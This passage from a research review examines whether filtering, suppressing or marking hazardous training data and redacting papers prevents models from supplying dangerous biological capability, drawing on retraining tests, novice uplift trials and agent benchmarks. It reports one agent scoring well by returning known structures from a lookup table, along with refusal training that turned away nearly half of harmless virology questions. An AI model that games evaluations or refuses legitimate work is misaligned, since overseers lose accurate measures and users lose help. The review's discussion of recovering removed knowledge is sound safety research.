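In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first removed the most medical documents from the training data, up to 20 per cent of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make that text less probable. The ordinary training in between helped the model keep its other abilities.

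They then ran the same kind of retraining test as Rathi and Radford. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering, words hidden | Document filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
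| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the largest model, suppression raised the amount of text needed about twentyfold over document filtering alone. It harmed the model's knowledge of biology less than hiding medical words did, but more than document filtering did.

These results make the advantage of token filtering look smaller. Rathi and Radford's largest model needed almost nine times as much retraining after hiding words as after removing documents. Glarou and Jaggi's needed just over twice as much. Their model was smaller and their filters removed different amounts of text, so the two results may not conflict. Hiding words worked better in both studies, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

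The amounts of text are also small. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 2.09 million tokens is roughly 1.6 million words, or about 300 research papers of 5,000 words each. For document filtering alone, 15 papers would be enough. When Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining well beyond this point, suppression lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions.

Fifteen papers is far less text than the 92 million tokens that Shilov and colleagues needed, or the 300 million that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. But the studies used different subjects, models and definitions of recovery. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the settings that restored each model fastest, and some of the early improvement may have come from learning the style of medical papers. Comparisons between methods within one study are therefore more reliable than the absolute amounts. A developer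 who quoted only the largest figure would give a false sense of security.

### Marking hazardous sentences

Some researchers think removing dangerous knowledge makes a model worse at recognising what it should refuse. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) kept the hazardous text and put a special marker before each sentence that scored above a hazard threshold. They trained existing models on the marked text, then fine-tuned them to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. The marker never appears in normal use, so the model should refuse.

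The table shows results for a model with 14 billion weights. The first two columns of figures come from multiple-choice tests, in which refusals count as wrong, so a score can fall below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The last two come from a separate test in which the model wrote its own answers.

| Method | Hazardous questions right | General and biology questions right | Hazardous questions refused | Neighbouring virology questions refused |
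|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% | 94.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Marking | 17.9% | 74.2% | 87.9% | 30.1% |

Refusal training alone blocked the most hazardous questions, but it also made the model refuse almost half the neighbouring questions. Marking gave up a little of that protection and kept much more of the model's usefulness. The researchers measured how well each model told the two groups apart with

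selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused / share of hazardous questions refused)

By this formula, using the virology questions as the harmless ones, marking scores 0.66 and refusal training alone scores 0.49.

The model that went through RMU seldom refused and usually gave wrong answers instead, which isn't always safe. At least one of three AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8 per cent of its answers to the hazardous questions, compared with 6.9 per cent for marking and 3.5 per cent for refusal training alone.

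Lee and colleagues tested whether knowledge itself improved refusals by varying the share of correct answers in the marked fine-tuning examples from 30 to 100 per cent. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match, so knowledge helped but much of the variation had other causes.

This seems to contradict Rathi and Radford. After they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model that had never seen medical words refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. But it only had to separate medicine from everything else, and it could recognize medical questions by their unfamiliar words. Rathi and Radford's filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model can therefore refuse a whole subject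 without understanding it, but it seems to need some knowledge of the subject to separate hazardous questions from harmless ones.

*Deep Ignorance* draws a related distinction between facts and tendencies. Other teams had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. The paper suggests that filtering works for precise facts found in relatively few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which take no special knowledge.

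Lee and colleagues compared marking with unlearning and refusal training but not with filtering, so their results don't show that marking is better than removing the text. Marking also relies on the company keeping control of the model. Typing the marker into a question didn't unlock the answers, but the researchers explicitly excluded attackers who have the weights. Those weights would still contain the hazardous knowledge, whereas a filtered model would first have to be trained on it.

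### Removing a subject and removing one item

The evidence that broad filtering removes knowledge is fairly consistent across medicine, general biology, the biological-threat proxy and viral proteins, but it comes mostly from models with fewer than seven billion weights. The best current models are far larger and can derive results that nobody has published, so they may be better at working out what a filter removed.

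Redacting a few items from an otherwise complete account differs from removing a whole subject, because the rest of the account can contain evidence of what is missing. Blacking out gallium in one chemistry textbook does little if the model has read about it in thousands of other places. Removing every mention of gallium from the training data would be much more effective, but the rest of chemistry would still contain evidence of the element. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev left a gap below aluminium in his periodic table because no known element fitted there. From the neighbouring elements, he predicted that the missing one would have an atomic weight of about 68. Gallium, discovered four years later, has an atomic weight of 69.7.

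If a filter removed all of chemistry, the model would lack the context to notice that anything was missing, but it would also be useless to chemists. Filtering therefore works partly by discarding the surrounding knowledge that redaction is meant to preserve. Even Rathi and Radford's token filter, which kept the rest of each document, removed medical words throughout the training data. A model that fails a medical exam after such filtering might still have been able to restore one missing drug name if it had been trained on the rest of medicine.

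Researchers could use harmless material to test how much of a subject a developer has to remove from training data before a model can no longer infer what is missing. For example, they could remove every mention of one chemical element, keep the rest of chemistry and ask the model to predict the element's properties. They could then repeat the experiment with the element's neighbours in the periodic table also removed, and again with all metals removed.

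## When a filled gap gives someone a real capability

The text a model produces to fill a gap in a redacted passage gives a person uplift only if it is correct, the person can tell that it is correct, and the person can carry out what it describes.

Suppose the ripening temperature is blacked out in a guide to making a difficult cheese, and a model guesses it correctly 30 per cent of the time. Even with the complete guide, only one beginner in five could make the cheese. A beginner who uses the model's first guess has a 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent chance of success. If beginners could test each guess instantly and ask for another, eight independent guesses would include the right temperature 1 − 0.7^8 = 94 per cent of the time. Their chance of success would still be only 0.94 × 0.2 = 19 per cent, because knowing the temperature would not make them more skilled.

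The uplift also depends on what beginners could do without the guide:

uplift = (chance of having the right completion × chance of carrying it out) − chance of success without the text

If 15 per cent of beginners succeed using other books, the tested suggestions raise that rate by about four percentage points. A beginner who relies on one untested suggestion instead of those books is nine percentage points less likely to succeed. Models also tend to repeat their mistakes, so eight suggestions from a real model would probably help less than eight independent ones.

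### Restoring a laboratory's decision

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gives AI agents a task that closely resembles restoring a deleted step. For each of 20 real laboratory decisions in drug discovery and genomics, the agents received the records that existed at the time, but not the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and had to choose the next step. The researchers graded each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

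GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent, and three other agents met between 18 and 30 per cent. The records were unlikely to be on the open internet, so the agents had to work from the evidence. Some of their answers may have been reasonable alternatives to the laboratory's choice, and 20 tasks is a small sample.

The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it. A redacted paper can easily contain such a hint, because the sentences around a cut may explain what the missing step was for.

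### Skills that texts leave out

Even complete instructions omit much of what their writers know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins described British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None of them succeeded from written sources alone, and every group that did succeed had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser.

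In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies this argument to weapons programmes. A Soviet institute sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff could not make the product until its designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant then took three more years, bringing the total to five, although the staff had the full text from the start.

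Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some of this knowledge belongs to teams rather than individuals and disappears when a team breaks up. Written instructions also need adapting to local equipment, supplies and even water. A model can suggest changes, but a user without the relevant training can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. An expert can judge them better but still has to test them.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) think this obstacle is smaller. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that much of what people call tacit knowledge breaks down into elements that a model can put into words. They questioned three models from 2024 about dangerous laboratory work and judged the guidance accurate. But their evidence comes from conversations, and a beginner could still fail with accurate guidance.

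In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object to treating all practical skill as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to adapt one takes months to years. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience, but they argue that a dangerous outcome may not require that much expertise.

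They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Those graduates had teachers and working laboratories, so the figure is better evidence that the skills are common than that they are easy to learn alone. The Soviet case may overstate the difficulty, because a state factory had to produce far more, and more consistently, than a small group might need to. Uplift depends on whether a model can replace the experienced colleague who looks at a failed attempt and explains what went wrong.

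### Novices with and without AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. They received objectives but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without some of their usual safety filters, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

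In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied biology problems that people could solve entirely on a computer. Ten participants from outside science and engineering alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds but little biology, each worked either with AI or without it.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial |
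|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time allowed | 8 weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Measure | Completed all three core tasks | Average accuracy |
| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| AI and internet | 5.2% | Just over 17% |

Five people succeeded in one group of the laboratory trial and four in the other, which does not rule out a useful benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

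Some other measures favoured the AI group. On one basic task, 68.8 per cent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had more completions on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

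These results offer support to both sides of the tacit knowledge debate. More than half the internet group learned the basic task without a teacher, which is consistent with Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can learn such skills. But few people in either group completed the core sequence. Both groups also rated YouTube, where a video can show a movement that is hard to describe, as more helpful than any single AI model.

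Participants struggled with choosing materials and a method, as well as with manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, in which participants had to make these choices on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis had credited 56 of them with requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 people who requested anything used the wrong combination and four more used the wrong method, leaving only 29 with a plan that could have worked.

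Twelve people completed the task, 21 per cent of the original 56 but 41 per cent of the 29 with a workable plan. Those 29 may also have been more skilled in the laboratory, so correcting everyone else's plan might not have raised the others' success rate to 41 per cent. Still, the models had often given wrong advice, and many participants had not noticed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

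Participants in the computer trial also had difficulty judging answers. When they said they were 100 per cent confident, those using AI were right only about 45 per cent of the time, and those without it about 35 per cent. On most of the problem sets, the best model working alone beat the novices with AI. On one set, models alone scored 49.2 per cent and novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. Some participants had probably rejected good answers or failed to ask the right questions.

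The benefit was still large. Accuracy was 17 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, about a 3.4-fold difference. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four sets with expert results, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

AI did not help participants on a long design task for which they already had the most important published paper. They scored 53.4 per cent with AI and 58.2 per cent without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because participants did not need to search for the paper, which a model could have helped with. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally omitted part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

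Neither trial tested redacted text, and both used models that are now well behind the best. A more direct trial could teach a harmless skill such as pottery glazing. One group would get a model and a redacted guide, and another would get the model alone. The difference between their finished pots would measure how much the redacted guide helped. A third group with the complete guide would show how much improvement the redaction had prevented.

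### Working without the missing text

A strong model may not need the guide. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to rebuild three AI tools used in biology. Some agents received the full paper describing a tool, while others received only the abstract, which omits nearly all of the method. Each agent had suitable training data and 12 hours on one graphics chip, with no internet access.

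One tool, ProteinMPNN, designs protein sequences to fit a given shape. The four agents' versions of it averaged 92.2 per cent of the original's score with the full paper and 84.5 per cent with only the abstract. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101 per cent from the abstract. All four agents also roughly matched a closed-source tool that designs molecules, whether or not they had the full paper. An average attempt cost about $13 for the molecule tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN.

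Each score covers one function, and a high score does not always mean that an agent rebuilt the tool. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, which generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores on that task by returning known structures from a table. Agents may also have remembered ProteinMPNN, whose paper and code are public. An automated check found possible or clear signs that the agent remembered the tool in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN and in 3 of 24 attempts at the molecule tool.

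Withholding the method therefore gave little protection to the two simpler tools. But the researchers supplied the training data, and collecting such data can take years of experiments. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that developers should look more closely at controlling access to data.

Papers leave gaps even when nobody intends to hide anything. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) notes that repeating a study usually means working out details the paper did not specify. Hughes trained an agent with 27 billion weights that did this better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers held back for testing. Other researchers reported in January 2026 that fine-tuning open models on apparently harmless outputs in a scientific field recovered part of a hazardous capability.

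In these cases, the missing information already existed somewhere. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is stronger evidence that models can derive what no document contains. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a type of logic problem with yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each of which can be satisfied in up to three ways. If the choices are which dishes to serve at a dinner, one condition might be "serve soup, leave out the fish or serve cake". Thirty dishes allow more than a billion possible menus, but anyone can check a proposed menu by reading the list of conditions.

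According to the hypothesis, solving the hardest 3-SAT problems with n choices takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where c is a fixed positive number. Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The new algorithm's exponent, o(n), becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as the problem grows, which contradicts the hypothesis. OpenAI released a separate refutation by its own AI on 26 October.

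The Claude model could not have copied this result from a published paper, and many papers had wrongly assumed that the hypothesis was true. A model that can overturn such an assumption might also be able to work out a method cut from a paper, at least in mathematics. Redacting the method would then mainly hinder people with weaker models, who currently include most of the public.

### When a computer can check the guess

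Mathematics suits this kind of search because a model can generate many ideas and discard the failures with little effort. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, notes that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof checked by Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. A checker like this lets a model be wrong many times with little consequence, though it doesn't find the proof. It also lets people confirm a proof they could not have written.

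Software often has an advantage similar to cryptography's. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a test in which models rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code. Someone who has the original program can run both versions on the same input and compare the results. The copy only has to match the original's behaviour, so many different completions would work.

Laboratory science rarely gives such quick or clear answers. Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) contrasts checking mathematical candidates, which costs almost nothing, with biomedical testing, which is slow, expensive and only partly informative. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) points out that everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. If a beginner's experiment fails, the model's suggestion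 may have been wrong, or the beginner may have carried out a correct suggestion badly.

OpenAI, for example, reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence that some designs attached to their intended targets, including at least one for each of the five targets. *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026) put the overall success rate at about 11 per cent.

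If each design had an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory would need to test about nine designs on average to find one that bound. It would need to test 26 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.89^26 is about 0.95. The real numbers would vary by target, since some are harder than others. Testing many designs at once saves time but still requires equipment, materials and skilled staff. Binding is also only an early requirement for a useful protein.

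An 11 per cent success rate would be excellent for a model writing proofs, because a proof checker could discard the failures. The rate is still impressive for proteins, but the model can't tell from its own reasoning which designs work, and neither could a person who had the designs but no laboratory.

Automation could make physical tests easier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments and coordinate the instruments. Users of such a laboratory may need less practical skill. But people built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, interpreted some of the results and dealt with equipment failures. Its demonstrations covered a narrow range of work and did not test whether novices could use it for anything dangerous. AI currently helps less with laboratory experiments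 than with other parts of research, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

Omissions are therefore easiest to reconstruct when there are few plausible candidates and each is easy to test. The examples below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to reconstruct.

| Omission | Plausible candidates | Test of a guess |
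|---|---|---|
| The name of a well-known element | Few | Look up its properties |
| One line of a mathematical proof | Few | Run a proof checker |
| The source code of a simple program | Many | Run both programs and compare |
| The firing temperature for an unusual clay | Few | Fire several pots |
| The formula of an unpublished glaze | Many | Mix and fire each version |

A fast test matters more as models improve, because a strong model can search through many candidates for the missing detail if it can quickly reject the wrong ones. When there are few candidates but testing is slow, the redaction mainly delays someone, and the length of the delay depends on how many tests they can run at once. The hardest omitted details to restore are those that someone found by experiment and that can't be worked out from the rest of the text.

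When a filled gap is easy to test, the result is often easy to use. A program that passes its tests is ready to run, so a person who restores its missing code may be able to use it immediately. But testing a laboratory procedure usually takes much of the skill needed to carry it out, so the people who would gain the most from a restored step are often the least able to check it.
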